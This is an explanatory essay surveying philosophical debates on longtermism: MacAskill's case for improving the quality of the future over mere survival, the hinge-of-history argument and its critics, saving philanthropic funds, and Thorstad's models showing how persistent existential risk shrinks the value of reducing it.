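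They have two main reasons for a low figure. First, most past societies accepted slavery, the subjugation of women or brutal punishment without noticing anything wrong, and according to many moral outlooks today, from religious conservatism to environmentalism, the present world has gone badly wrong too. Second, they think of the future's value as a product of many factors, so a serious failure in one removes most of the value even if the others go well. For example, a society that scored 60% on each of five factors would achieve only 8% of the possible value.

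The treatment of digital minds could be one such factor. If people own conscious software and use it as they like, vast numbers of minds may have far worse lives than they could have had. If the software gets the vote, it may soon outnumber human voters and control society, which anyone who thinks human values have special importance would see as a disaster. These examples make it easier to believe that a rich and peaceful civilisation could go wrong, but they also show how hard it is to know in advance what would make it better.

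Some of the disagreement is about definitions. In MacAskill's model, failing to survive means ending up within about 0.1% of zero value. But if existential catastrophe covers anything that permanently destroys most of the future's value, then a civilisation stuck at 10% of its potential value has suffered one, and preventing that counts as reducing existential risk. One reply to *Against Maxipok* defends a weaker form of Dichotomy along these lines, suggesting that most lock-ins that push civilisation away from the best outcomes would destroy over 90% of its value. Maxipok would then cover most of what MacAskill wants to prevent, though not a permanent 5% loss.

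### Which worlds need saving

*Better Futures* also argues that preventing an existential catastrophe does less good than it first appears, because the need to prevent one is evidence that the world was in a bad state. Suppose the world is equally likely to be well run, with a 2% risk of catastrophe and a future worth 19%, or badly run, with a 38% risk and a future worth 1%. The average future is worth 10%. But 95% of the catastrophes happen in the badly run world, so the average future saved by preventing one is worth only 0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 19%, or 1.9%. On these invented figures, preventing a catastrophe does about a fifth as much good as the 10% average suggests.

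*Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?* (MacAskill, 2025) presented the essays on the EA Forum, where several readers questioned this step. The commenter Larks argued that competition between companies and countries increases the danger from AI but has also driven much of human progress, so a world that needed saving might have an unusually good future. MacAskill accepted the history, with caveats, but doubted that competition would work as well after AGI, when scientific progress would no longer distinguish free societies from others. Ben West pointed out that much of the risk depends on how hard it is to make AI safe, which has little to do with how well run the world is. MacAskill replied that a well-run world would probably have dealt with any solvable safety problem without the extra help. None of them had data, and the size of the discount depends almost entirely on how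 strongly danger and bad government are correlated.

### If another civilisation took humanity's place

If humans went extinct, another civilisation might still arise on Earth or settle this part of the universe. In *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), one of Forethought's *Better Futures* essays, MacAskill estimates a more than 50% chance that another species would eventually build a civilisation if most other mammals survived. Evolution would have hundreds of millions of years to produce high intelligence again. If no other species did so, he thinks there is about a 50% chance that aliens would eventually settle the region.

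In MacAskill's example, both chances are 50%, so the probability that nobody replaces humanity is 0.5 × 0.5, or 25%. Reducing the risk of human extinction by one percentage point then makes it only 0.25 percentage points more likely that any civilisation exists. If the replacements would be as good as a human civilisation on average, preventing extinction is worth 75% less than it would be if nothing could replace humanity.

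The discount depends on how good the replacements would be. If they were half as good, it would fall to 37.5%. If they were more than a third better, preventing human extinction would make the long-term future worse. The discount also depends on the type of disaster. A virus that killed only people would leave other mammals to evolve. If a disaster destroyed most complex life, aliens would be almost the only possible replacement, and the discount would be nearer 50%.

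Even a 75% discount makes little difference to the standard argument, because the numbers involved are so large. Greaves and MacAskill calculated that, on their low estimate of the future's size, pandemic spending saves 200 lives per $100. That falls to 50 after the discount, which is still 2,000 times as many as the same money would save if spent on bednets. The discount matters much more when the choice is between preventing extinction and improving the futures in which humanity survives.

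An AI system that killed or disempowered humanity would probably build its own civilisation. Forethought's essay points out that preventing such a takeover is good for the long-term future only if the AI civilisation would be worse than a human one, which is a judgement about quality. Someone who believes that only extinction has predictable long-term effects therefore has no long-term reason to prevent AI takeover. That would be a large concession, because on Greaves and MacAskill's most restricted estimate of the future's size, AI was the only cause that still clearly beat bednets. MacAskill suspects that most readers think an AI civilisation would be worse, but he sees no strong reason to judge that while refusing to judge whether the future would go better under American or Chinese dominance.

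### Why survival might still come first

Whether a policy will improve the future is harder to judge than whether it will help humanity survive. In the discussion of MacAskill's forum post, a commenter called JackM wrote that survival is good only if the future is good, so promoting flourishing is the more reliable aim. Ben West replied that, in practice, policies that reliably make the future flourish are much harder to find, while preventing human extinction often seems among the most reliable things anyone can do. He gave the example of legal rights for digital beings, which might protect them from abuse but also leave humans hopelessly outnumbered. MacAskill agreed with JackM about the goal but accepted West's point that any particular attempt to improve the future might turn out badly.

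Governments may also find it easier to agree on survival than on values. According to a reply to *Against Maxipok*, the United States, China and Russia might all promise not to do anything that would end the world, but would find it much harder to agree on which values to make permanent, or even on a procedure for choosing them. People who gave up on agreement might try to impose their preferred future on everyone else.

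MacAskill expects work on the quality of the future to be more neglected than work on survival, because far more people care about surviving. Hardly anyone wants to die in the next ten years, and he estimates that Americans would together pay over $1 trillion to avoid a 0.1% chance of a catastrophe that killed everyone. Very few people care whether society will be making a subtle moral mistake thousands of years from now. In the same discussion, Rohin Shah thought this gave people too much credit, because they often fail to protect themselves when doing so takes foresight, and a group can act disastrously even if most of its members are sensible. A widespread wish to survive therefore doesn't guarantee that anyone is doing enough to ensure survival, although MacAskill could still be right that work on quality gets even less attention.

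A more basic complaint is that MacAskill and Assadi attack a stronger rule than the one Bostrom proposed. One forum critic argued that Maxipok was only a rule of thumb, so it should be judged by how often it leads to good decisions compared with the alternatives. A single hypothetical example involving a world government can't settle that. To replace Maxipok, its opponents would need to show that people who try to improve the futures in which civilisation survives usually do more good than people who try to prevent catastrophe. A later LessWrong post, *Focusing on flourishing even when survival is unlikely*, sides with MacAskill but grants that people "won't go badly wrong" by putting survival first, though it denies that this priority follows from the enormous value of the future.

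Some people put survival first because they think the danger is much greater than 20%. In the LessWrong discussion of *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?*, Seth Herd, who works on AI alignment, objected that the risk from AI alone is too high to call survival nearly assured. MacAskill replied that if surviving futures are worth 10% of the best, quality remains the larger problem as long as existential risk this century is below 90%. Herd largely accepted this, but said he had seen little conflict between aiming for survival and aiming for flourishing because he expected people who solved alignment to go on to build a nearly ideal future, which is a version of the convergence argument.

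In practice the two aims often overlap. During an EA Forum debate week on the same choice, one contributor to the *Discussion Thread* doubted that the division is as clear as people think. For example, MacAskill expects nuclear war to do disproportionate damage to the democracies of North America and Europe, and so leave a less democratic world even if humanity survived.

His own goal is viatopia, his term for a state of society with very low existential risk, many moral outlooks and no major options closed off, from which people could work out what the best future would be. To get there, he and Assadi suggest delaying irreversible decisions, requiring governments to renew major treaties at intervals, and keeping any single country or company from controlling AGI. Someone who puts survival first could support much of this. The two sides would still disagree when keeping options open makes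 extinction more likely, as it would if governments refused to form the world government and left the terrorists with their 1% chance.

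## The case that our own time is probably not special

People who agree about what the future needs might still do the most good by leaving the work to later generations, because money grows, knowledge improves, and the decisive moment may be centuries away. MacAskill made this case in 2020 against Parfit's claim that we live at the hinge of history. His argument relies on the concept of influentialness, which covers only the good that direct spending can do, not investment. By investment he means both buying financial assets and using one's time to recruit more people who want to do good impartially.

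A person's influence depends on how much good they could do, whether or not they do it. MacAskill imagines someone in 1910 who knew what Hitler would become and could have talked him out of politics, but chose not to. That person would count as highly influential even though history went on as before. Knowledge matters because it affects the odds of choosing well. If a donor today has a 60% chance of finding the right use for some money, and a later donor has an 80% chance, then passing the money on raises the expected benefit by a fifth of the value of the right choice.

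The later donor would also have more to spend. At a real return of 5% a year, money grows about 17,000-fold in 200 years. The world economy would grow too, but if returns stay one percentage point above economic growth, the fund's share of the economy still rises sevenfold. Two centuries are a negligible part of a billion-year future, so a longtermist seems to lose little by waiting. If the good done rose in proportion to the money spent, today's opportunities would have to be 17,000 times better than those of the 2220s to justify spending now. Diminishing returns and the risk that the fund is lost or misused would lower that figure, but someone who wants to spend now still needs a reason to think the present is unusual.

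### The base-rate argument

MacAskill tests the strong claim that people alive today are among the very most influential, say the top million, of the astronomical number of people who will ever live. He first asks how likely this is before considering evidence about nuclear weapons or AI. He uses Bostrom's self-sampling assumption, which is that people should reason as if they were randomly drawn from everyone who ever lives. If *n* people ever live, the chance of being in the top *m* on any measure is then *m*/*n*. In the same way, a random Scot's chance of being among the hundred funniest people in Scotland is 100 in 5.4 million.

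If people settle 0.1% of the stars in the Milky Way, with as many people around each as now live on Earth, about 10<sup>24</sup> people are still to come. The prior chance of being among the million most influential people ever is 10<sup>6</sup> ÷ 10<sup>24</sup>, or 1 in 10<sup>18</sup>. MacAskill compares this to dealing three royal flushes in a row from a well-shuffled pack. If only a hundred trillion people are still to come, the chance is 1 in 100 million.

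Evidence can overcome a low prior if it is strong enough. The usual measure of its strength is the Bayes factor, the probability of the evidence if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. (A footnote in MacAskill's paper instead gives the ratio of the claim's probability to that of its denial, given the evidence, but his calculation uses the correct ratio.) Multiplying the prior odds by the Bayes factor gives the new odds. Going from a probability of 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 means raising the odds from about 10<sup>-8</sup> to 1/9, so the evidence must be roughly ten million times more likely if the claim is true than if it is false. Starting from 1 in 10<sup>18</sup>, the factor would have to be about 10<sup>17</sup>.

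By comparison, a randomised trial that just reaches the usual threshold for statistical significance has a Bayes factor of around 3, and a factor of 100 counts as "decisive". The arguments that this is a pivotal time are informal, mostly concern future events and had received little criticism from outsiders when MacAskill wrote. He saw no reason to give them much more weight than a good trial, let alone three million times as much.

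### Perfect order in a pack of cards

People are sometimes right to believe that something very improbable has happened. A shuffled pack of cards can come out in about 10<sup>68</sup> different orders, yet anyone who deals the cards face up should believe the order they see. If the cards come out in perfect sequence, suit by suit, another explanation is that nobody shuffled the pack. A fair shuffle is as likely to produce this order as any other. But even if the chance that nobody shuffled was only one in a million beforehand, it is now about 10<sup>62</sup> times more likely than a fair shuffle.

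MacAskill calls a conclusion "fishy" when there is a reasonably likely alternative explanation for why it seems true. He thinks the hinge claim is fishy because poor reasoning could easily lead people to believe it. Current events are more vivid to us than events in the distant past or future. People who want more action against extinction, among whom he includes Parfit and himself, may also be too ready to accept that the danger is high. The Qin dynasty philosopher Li Si made a similar claim about his own time when he urged his ruler to conquer the rival states at once because this was "the one moment in ten thousand ages".

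MacAskill tried to quantify the problem in an earlier forum post, *Are we living at the most influential time in history?* (2019). He supposed that people in one of the last hundred centuries would have had seemingly strong evidence that they lived at the decisive time. He considered this a conservative estimate, given the birth of several world religions, the Reformation, the industrial revolution and two world wars. That is a false alarm rate of 1%, so such evidence has a Bayes factor of at most 100, which would raise a prior of 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 1,000.

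This is a better test than the comparison with a trial, because it depends on how often such evidence misleads people. But it counts a religious revelation and the invention of the hydrogen bomb as the same kind of evidence. Counting only periods when people had a plausible means of ending civilisation would leave less than a century of history, too little to show how often such alarms are false.

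In a footnote to the post, MacAskill put the probability that this is the most influential time between 0.1% and 1%, after allowing for the ways in which the present is unusual. He described the range as "very made-up". The 2020 paper gives no figure and says only that the claim is quite unlikely to be true.

### Is the prior really so low?

Toby Ord replied in the comments on MacAskill's post that the argument depends mostly on its prior, and that the prior is the wrong one. Extinction and lock-in can each happen only once. If such an event has the same unknown chance of happening in every century, it is therefore more likely to come in any given early century than in any given late one. Ord illustrated this with a rule from the mathematician Laplace, which gives a chance of 1/(*n* + 2) that something happens in the next period after *n* periods without it.

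*Homo sapiens* has existed for about 2,000 centuries, so the rule gives this century a chance of roughly 1 in 2,000. Ord preferred to count lives instead of years. About a twentieth of all the people who have ever lived are alive now, which raises the chance to around 5%, or 2.5% on a slightly different version of the rule. He thought the evidence could easily push either figure above 10%.

MacAskill objected that on this rule the first person who ever lived should have been 50% sure of being the strongest person ever, even knowing that billions would follow. The rule's answer also depends on whether the count starts with the first humans, the first mammals or the industrial revolution. Ord answered that he would not use the rule for strength when the total population is known. He also objected that MacAskill's method implies that extinction or lock-in in the next century is almost impossible,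 just by assuming a long future.

In a published reply, *The hinge of history hypothesis* (2022), the philosopher Andreas Mogensen makes a similar complaint. Parfit's hinge is a time when human survival is in doubt, he points out, whereas MacAskill's version of the claim includes the assumption that humanity survives and fills many star systems. Anyone who knew that version to be true would have no reason to worry about extinction. Mogensen repairs the claim by saying only that the *expected* number of future people is astronomical.

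That changes the prior. Let *N* be the number of people now alive or still to come, in millions. If *N* is known, a person's chance of being in the top million is 1/*N*. If it is unknown, the right prior is the average of 1/*N* over all the possible values, E(1/*N*), and not 1 divided by the average, 1/E(*N*). The two can be enormously different. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the present generation of 7.7 billion is the last, so that *N* is 7,700, and a 90% chance that *N* is 10<sup>18</sup>:

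- 1/E(*N*) = 1 ÷ (0.9 × 10<sup>18</sup>), or about 10<sup>-18</sup>
- E(1/*N*) = 0.1/7,700 + 0.9/10<sup>18</sup>, or about 1.3 × 10<sup>-5</sup>

The correct prior is about 1 in 77,000, thirteen orders of magnitude higher than MacAskill's 1 in 10<sup>18</sup>. Nearly all of that probability comes from the possibility that the future is short, even though a long future accounts for nearly all of the expected population.

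A prior of 1 in 77,000 is still low. Raising it to 1 in 10 would take a Bayes factor of more than 8,000, and MacAskill allowed at most 100. But much of this improbability comes from asking whether someone is among the million most influential people when billions are alive. Even if this generation were certain to be the last, a random member would have only a 1 in 7,700 chance of being in the top million. If the question is instead whether this generation will be more influential than any later one, a 10% chance that it is the last gives a prior of at least 10%, though partly for the trivial reason that there would be no later generations to compare it with.

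MacAskill had partly anticipated this. In a March 2020 correction to his post, he accepted that the overall prior depends on how long civilisation is likely to last. He said the discussion should focus on the joint claim that this is the most influential century *and* that an enormous future lies ahead, because people who believe we live in a time of perils think both will probably turn out true if people act wisely. Mogensen's average doesn't support the joint claim, because short futures no longer count towards it.

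But a donor deciding what to do today cannot assume survival. In MacAskill's model, the risk of extinction is a separate discount on money saved for later. On its own, a 10% chance that nobody will be left to spend the fund reduces a 17,000-fold return by only a tenth. The risk matters far more if spending today could reduce it, and the base-rate argument doesn't settle whether it could.

Mogensen also considers whether counting people who have already lived could still justify a low prior. There have been at least 100 billion of them, so the chance of being among the million most influential is at most 1 in 100,000. He sets this argument aside because nobody can send money to people in the past, and because MacAskill himself thinks that people today are more influential than anyone before them.

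### Penalising enormous leverage

The economist Robin Hanson had proposed a related adjustment in response to the puzzle known as Pascal's mugging. A stranger demands five dollars and threatens to kill an unimaginably large number of people if he doesn't get it. He can name a number large enough to make paying look worthwhile, however small the chance that he is telling the truth. Hanson argued that only a tiny share of people can be in a position to decide the fate of *N* others, so the prior probability of being one of them should shrink in proportion to 1/*N*. The product of *N* and 1/*N* is always 1, so the stranger gains nothing by naming a larger number.

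Eliezer Yudkowsky (2013), in *Pascal's Muggle*, found no better prior than this "leverage penalty" plus a penalty for complicated hypotheses. He was still unhappy with the result, because how seriously one takes the stranger then depends only on the strength of his evidence, not on how many lives he says are at stake. A steep penalty is also very hard to overcome, since someone who really could save 10<sup>50</sup> people would need evidence with a Bayes factor of about 10<sup>50</sup> before believing it was even as likely as not.

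With a full penalty, assuming a larger future would no longer strengthen the longtermist case. Greaves and MacAskill's programmes look ten billion times more cost-effective with 10<sup>24</sup> future lives than with 10<sup>14</sup>. The penalty would cancel that difference by proportionally reducing the chance that a donor today can affect so many people, and the case would then depend on the evidence for that influence.

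### Ways in which the present is unusual

MacAskill accepts that the present differs from most of a long future in at least two important ways. Everyone lives on one planet, so civilisation is tiny compared with what it might become, and a given sum of money is an unusually large share of its resources. Almost anyone can also contact almost anyone else instantly, while a message to the nearest star would take four years. He thinks these differences should raise the probability of the hinge claim a good deal.

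Economic growth is also unusually fast and cannot continue at this rate for long. Even at 2% a year, the world economy would, after 10,000 years, produce 10<sup>19</sup> times today's output for every atom in the galaxy. Rapid progress makes it more likely that people will soon invent the technologies that decide the future. If there is even a 10% chance that the most influential time comes during a period of such rapid growth, there is at least a 10% chance that it falls in the same 10,000 years as the present.

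Neither feature singles out the people alive now. Civilisation may stay mostly on Earth for thousands of years, and even after it spreads through the solar system, messages will take only hours. Fast growth may also make patient altruists less effective, because they are usually best at long projects that others neglect, and nobody can plan such projects well when technology changes unpredictably. MacAskill concludes that the most influential people could easily be born in the next few millennia, but are probably not alive today.

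A donor, however, only needs to compare the present with times that savings can reach. MacAskill considers a claim restricted to the next thousand years and finds it much more plausible, though still unlikely. The probability depends on whether we count people or centuries. If 100 billion people live in that period, a person's chance of being among the million most influential is 1 in 100,000. If we count centuries and treat them as equally likely, each of the ten has a 10% chance of being the most influential, which is the 2019 post's threshold for "significant" belief in the hinge. With centuries as the unit, the base-rate argument has little force, and the case for waiting depends on whether later centuries will offer better opportunities.

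### The argument from past progress

MacAskill argues by induction from the past that later generations will be better placed than we are to do good. A well-educated European in 1600 believed that witches could summon storms and that mice grew out of piles of straw. This person knew nothing about the danger from asteroids, could have done nothing about it, and would probably have accepted slavery, torture and the persecution of heretics. MacAskill thinks it fairly clear that they should have passed any money for good causes down to the present.

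He makes the same comparison, less confidently, with 1920 and 1970. Scientists developed the idea of nuclear winter only in the 1980s, and population ethics became a serious field only after Parfit's 1984 book. In each case, later people knew more about what to do and had better means of doing it. Since knowledge will probably keep growing, he expects later people to be more influential than those alive now. People need not wait forever to act, because learning will eventually slow down and every delay leaves less of the future to improve.

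Part of the argument depends on moral progress being real. The 2019 post acknowledges that someone who sees values as personal commitments has less reason to wait. A Victorian with this view might have preferred promoting Victorian values clumsily to funding people who would skilfully promote different ones.

Mogensen finds the argument odd. The claim that people now are more influential than everyone before them also treats our time as special, and the self-sampling assumption gives it a low prior too. Earlier people also shaped the world that later people inherited, so it would be surprising if they had less influence. MacAskill can say they had less only because he counts much of what they could have achieved through their successors as investment, which his definition of influence excludes.

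The argument therefore depends heavily on the line between investing and spending, and Mogensen can't tell where that line falls. MacAskill classes time spent recruiting impartial altruists as investment. Yet he also suggests that people in 1600 might have had good opportunities to spend directly on shaping lasting values, for example through religious institutions. It is hard to see why persuading people to oppose judicial torture should count as spending if persuading them to become altruists counts as investment. One natural definition would count anything done for a distant benefit as investment, but then all longtermist work would be investment, and the question of whether to spend or save would disappear.

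Mogensen's last objection is that MacAskill looks at the wrong trend. A donor has to compare spending with investing at the same date. Suppose that spending $100 directly did 1 unit of good in 1600 and 5 in 1900, and would do 10 today. Suppose also that investing $100 did exactly as much good as spending it on each date. The value of direct spending has risen throughout, but this gives no reason to prefer investing today.

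In this example, if the money from 1600 had kept its value until 1900 and someone had then spent it well, it would have done at least 5 units of good, not 1. The two options can stay equal only if savings usually fail to reach their purpose, perhaps because of war, confiscation or heirs with other priorities. Most savings may well have failed in this way, but MacAskill's argument needs evidence about how often long-lived funds are spent as their founders would have wished, and he doesn't provide it.

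Other philosophers doubt that any definition of the hinge is adequate. In *When and What Is the "Hinge of History"?*, Roussos, Adler and colleagues (2025) examined six existing definitions and one of their own. They found that none fully met their three criteria, which were that a definition should centre on human agency, be relevant to decisions and have implications for the use of resources. They recommend looking at specific risks and decisions instead, since strong action doesn't require the present to be the most critical moment in history. MacAskill made a similar point in 2019. He said that even a 0.1% chance of being at the hinge might justify long-term work over short-term work, and that longtermists who were sure they were not at the hinge could still save resources for people who would be.

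### From centuries to years

By 2025 MacAskill was working mainly on AI. In an interview with 80,000 Hours that year, Rob Wiblin asked him about his earlier scepticism. MacAskill said he had relied on the "outside view", the assumption that broad trends will continue and that any given time is unlikely to be special. Taking the "inside view" means trying to understand the mechanisms behind a particular change. He had been informally comparing the two and thought the inside view had led to better predictions about the spread of coronavirus, the arrival of vaccines, the growth of solar power and progress in AI.

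He also said that the evidence about AI had become much stronger, and that he now took seriously the possibility of human-level AI within three to five years. He argued that investment in AI was growing from a tiny share of the economy to a large one, which can happen only once, so the next five or ten years "really are a special time". This clearly revises the outlook behind the 2020 paper. But in explaining the change, he gave no new probability that people today are among the most influential ever. In Forethought's essay on path dependence, he estimates how much of the future this century will settle, which is a different question.

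The successful predictions are weaker evidence for the hinge claim than for fast change. MacAskill said he wished he had kept a more formal record, and that superforecasters, people whose past predictions were unusually accurate, don't share many of his views. Predicting the course of an epidemic or the price of solar panels is also different from judging that no later generation will have a better chance to improve the future.

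His practical advice has changed more clearly than his estimate. MacAskill (2025), in *Effective altruism in the age of AGI*, urged the effective altruism movement to work on making the transition to a society with AGI go well, including neglected topics such as the welfare and character of AI systems. He still favours saving, but for years instead of centuries. In Forethought's *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?* (2026), he and his colleague Tom Davidson discuss holding most philanthropic money until AI begins to improve very rapidly. They think investors who anticipate this could multiply their money by 10 to 100, whereas a tenfold gain at 5% a year would take 47 years.

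They argue that money would also buy more at that point because AI could do work for which charities now struggle to find staff. To prevent donors from changing their minds, they suggest irrevocably giving the money to independent foundations bound by a constitution. They think the case for waiting is much weaker for small donors. MacAskill's main worry is that good philanthropy may depend on learning slowly from experience, which AI labour could not speed up.

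*Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion* (Carol N, 2026), a reply on the blog of the charity funding platform Manifund, reports that a draft by MacAskill suggested large donors might give away about 5% of their philanthropic budget before the end of 2029. Carol N argues for 30–50%, partly because many future donors already hold shares in AI companies, so their wealth will grow as fast as any money saved now. A billion dollars might be half of all philanthropic funding this year, but if it were saved and grew tenfold, it would be only 1% of a trillion-dollar annual total. Carol N adds that new organisations need time to work out what to do and earn trust, and that people may have lost much of their influence over what happens next by the time AI can run a foundation.

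## The case that continuing risk makes the stakes much smaller

Preventing extinction now does much less good if another disaster soon follows. Bostrom's exchange rate assumed that civilisation would last a billion years once it had escaped the present danger. In *High risk, low reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2023) works out what follows if every century is dangerous. He concludes that the higher people think the risk is, the weaker their case for reducing it.

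Many longtermists think the risk is very high. Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at one in six. Experts at a 2008 conference in Oxford gave a median estimate of 19% for human extinction by 2100. The astronomer Martin Rees gave a 50% chance that civilisation would collapse, though people might survive that. All three figures are judgements, because there is no record of similar civilisations from which to calculate a rate. Thorstad uses 20% per century as a typical pessimistic estimate.

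### The Simple Model

Thorstad starts with a model that Ord had used. Each century of human life has the same value, *v*, and each carries the same risk of extinction, *r*. A century counts only if humanity survives it. The chance of that is 1 − *r* for this century, (1 − *r*)<sup>2</sup> for the next, and so on, so the future is worth:

*v*(1 − *r*) + *v*(1 − *r*)<sup>2</sup> + *v*(1 − *r*)<sup>3</sup> + … = *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*

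At a risk of 20% the future is worth four centuries. At 0.1% it is worth 999.

Now suppose that someone cuts this century's risk by a fraction *f* and leaves later risks unchanged. The chance of surviving the century rises by *f* × *r*. Survival brings the value of this century and of the future beyond it, which together come to *v*/*r*. Multiplying the two gives *fv*, and the level of risk has cancelled out. A 10% cut is therefore worth a tenth of a century in both cases:

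- at 20% risk, survival becomes 2 percentage points likelier and is worth 5 centuries: 0.02 × 5 = 0.1
- at 0.1% risk, survival becomes 0.01 percentage points likelier and is worth 1,000 centuries: 0.0001 × 1,000 = 0.1

Even removing all of this century's risk would add only one century's worth of value. A cut of one percentage point is worth less when the risk is higher. Lowering the risk from 2% to 1% is worth 50 years of value, but lowering it from 20% to 19% is worth only five. In Bostrom's calculation, a cut of one percentage point was worth ten million years.

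Reducing existential risk can still be worth the money even if the risk continues. On Greaves and MacAskill's restricted estimate of the future's size, spending on AI safety saves a life for $1. If humanity instead faces a total risk of 20% in every century, with ten billion people in each, survival is worth only 50 billion lives and the cost rises to $2,000 per life, still half the cost of saving one with bednets. If AI accounted for the whole 20%, instead of the 0.1% Greaves and MacAskill assume, and the money still prevented the same share of AI catastrophes, it would save a life for $10. Thorstad accepts that some work on existential risk may be justified by its benefits to people alive today, but he denies that it is astronomically better than, say, fighting poverty.

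Constant risk affects trajectory changes differently from risk reduction. A permanent 5% improvement in every later century is worth 5% of the whole future, which is 0.2 centuries if the risk per century is 20% and 50 centuries if it is 0.1%. So on the Simple Model, in a fairly safe world, MacAskill's priority of improving the futures in which humanity survives is worth more than cutting this century's risk.

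### Growth, and cuts that last

Later centuries may be better or more populous than this one. Thorstad considers linear growth, in which the tenth century from now is ten times as valuable as the present one, and quadratic growth, in which it is a hundred times as valuable. He also tries cubic growth, which would roughly fit a civilisation spreading through space in all directions at a fixed speed. A 10% cut in this century's risk is then worth, in present centuries:

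| Growth in value | 20% risk | 2% risk | 0.2% risk | 0.02% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Linear | 0.5 | 5 | 50 | 500 |
| Quadratic | 4.5 | 495 | 49,950 | 5 million |
| Cubic | 60.5 | 73,505 | 75 million | 75 billion |

Growth raises every figure, but it helps optimists about risk far more than pessimists, who expect few people to be around to enjoy it.

These growth curves all start slowly. A commenter on Thorstad's 2022 forum post, *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, thought that value would instead rise sharply and then level off. Based on the share of the Sun's energy that people now use, the commenter doubted that this century's value was within a factor of a billion of what later centuries could reach. If value rose a billionfold by the next century and then levelled off, a 10% cut in this century's risk would be worth about 80 million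 present centuries, even if every later century carried a 20% risk. Thorstad replied that he had not considered growth of this shape and invited the commenter to work it out. His result therefore depends on slow growth as well as on constant risk.

People today might also reduce the risk in later centuries. If they could cut it by the same fraction *f* in every century, the gain would be *f*/(1 − *f*) × *v*/*r*. At 20% risk per century, a permanent 10% cut is worth five-ninths of a century, and a permanent 90% cut is worth 45 centuries. Thorstad doubts that anyone could achieve a permanent cut, since an institution founded now would have to last, or leave successors, for millions of years.

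### The time of perils

Most people who think the risk is high don't expect it to stay high. The astronomer Carl Sagan imagined that many planets produce a species that discovers science and soon gains the power to destroy itself. Some of these species limit what they may do and pass safely through the "time of perils", while others perish. Ord takes a similar view of the present century.

Thorstad finds that this picture can rescue the argument for astronomical stakes, but only if the danger is short and the later risk is very low. Take a 20% risk in this century and the next, followed by 0.1% for ever. The chance of reaching safety is 0.8 × 0.8, or 64%. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth, to 18%, raises it to 0.82 × 0.8, or 65.6%. The safe future is worth 999 centuries, so an extra 1.6 percentage points is worth 16. (The draft's text gives 160 at this point, but its formula and table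 both give 16.) Other assumptions give these values, again in centuries:

| Later risk per century | 2 dangerous centuries | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 8.3 | 2.8 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 82 | 26.9 | 3 | 0.1 |

Thorstad compares this to a person with a 20% chance of dying each day. If the danger lasts for a weekend, it makes sense to spend a lot to survive it. If it lasts for a year, the person will almost certainly die whatever they do, and would do better to enjoy the time left.

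### Will people become wiser or safer?

Sagan thought that humanity had become powerful without becoming wise. Ord hopes it will mature as a young person does, by acquiring "civilizational virtues" such as patience and prudence. Thorstad objects that neither explains why humanity would mature soon or how that would make extinction thousands of times less likely. Citizens' assemblies and commissioners for future generations might make governments somewhat more patient, but voters would probably reject a government far more patient than themselves. Thorstad accepts that political unity might make countries care up to twenty times as much about existential risk, but that is still too little to reduce the risk so much.

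The forum commenter who proposed faster growth found large falls in risk less surprising, because engineers routinely achieve them with aircraft and computers. But engineers can learn from earlier failures, which is impossible when the failure is extinction.

Settling other planets would protect people from asteroids and supervolcanoes. But Ord puts all such natural risks at only one in 10,000 over the next century, so removing them would barely change his one-in-six estimate of total existential risk. An engineered disease could travel to Mars with the settlers. Settlements around distant stars would have years to prepare for a disaster elsewhere, but Thorstad expects them to take many millennia to establish. By then, fifty or more dangerous centuries would have passed, and on his figures a 10% cut in today's risk would be worth only a tenth of a century.

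The researcher Carl Shulman gives more specific reasons in a comment reproduced in the EA Forum's *Time of perils* entry. He expects the risk to approach zero within a few centuries. He thinks cheap detection and sterilisation would stop epidemics, local production would let economies recover from disruption, and advanced AI might block other threats and enforce treaties. Unlike growing wisdom, these developments would deal directly with man-made dangers. But Shulman gives each only a line, and his forecast requires defences to improve faster than weapons.

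### Will richer societies buy more safety?

The economist Leopold Aschenbrenner thinks people could become safer without becoming wiser. As people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and they value their lives more. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) calls the result a "pivot to safety", in which a rich society accepts slower growth for a better chance of survival.

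*Existential Risk and Growth* (Aschenbrenner 2019) set out the original model, in which the risk at any moment is proportional to *C*<sup>ε</sup>/*H*<sup>β</sup>. *C* is total consumption, *H* is the output of safety goods such as better laboratory protection, and the exponents measure how strongly each affects risk. If both *C* and *H* double, the risk is multiplied by 2<sup>ε−β</sup>. Growth alone therefore makes the world safer if β is larger than ε, but if ε is larger, society has to move workers and scientists into safety. Aschenbrenner shows that even a society with little concern for the distant future may do this once it is rich enough, in which case risk rises and later falls, as some economists believe pollution does when countries develop. But if ε is much larger than β and research brings rapidly diminishing returns, catastrophe is unavoidable.

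Humanity has a chance of avoiding catastrophe forever only if risk falls quickly enough. If the risk is 10% this century and halves every century, that chance is about 81%. If the risk is 10% this century, then a half of that, a third, a quarter and so on, it also approaches zero, but catastrophe is certain eventually. In the forum discussion, Thorstad pointed out that Aschenbrenner's model, which shows what happens if risk falls fast enough, does not explain why it should.

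Thorstad's paper raises three other objections. Most people who fear extinction blame new technology, not consumption. Safety research can itself be dangerous, because equipment for steering asteroids away from the Earth could also steer them towards it. Finally, the model assumes that society divides its resources in the best way, whereas each country would prefer that others pay for global safety.

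A later version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner's *Existential Risk and Growth* (2024), addresses part of this by making the risk proportional to *A*<sup>α</sup>*x*<sup>β</sup>, where *A* is the level of technology and *x* is the share of possible consumption that society allows itself. Technology now raises the risk directly, and society gains safety by giving up consumption, for instance by banning dangerous production methods. Suppose that α is 1, β is 2 and technology advances a hundredfold. If *x* stays the same, the risk also rises a hundredfold. If society cuts *x* to a twentieth of its former level, the risk falls to a quarter of what it was, and people still consume five times as much as before.

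This deals with the complaint about consumption and makes safety less dependent on risky research, but it doesn't show that real governments would choose a low *x*. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) adds that the pivot may never come if AI systems acquire fixed values before anyone realises that growth is raising the risk. Timing is also a problem, because in the 2019 model risk could keep rising for several centuries before it fell, and in Thorstad's table the figure drops from 16 to 2.8 if there are ten dangerous centuries instead of two.

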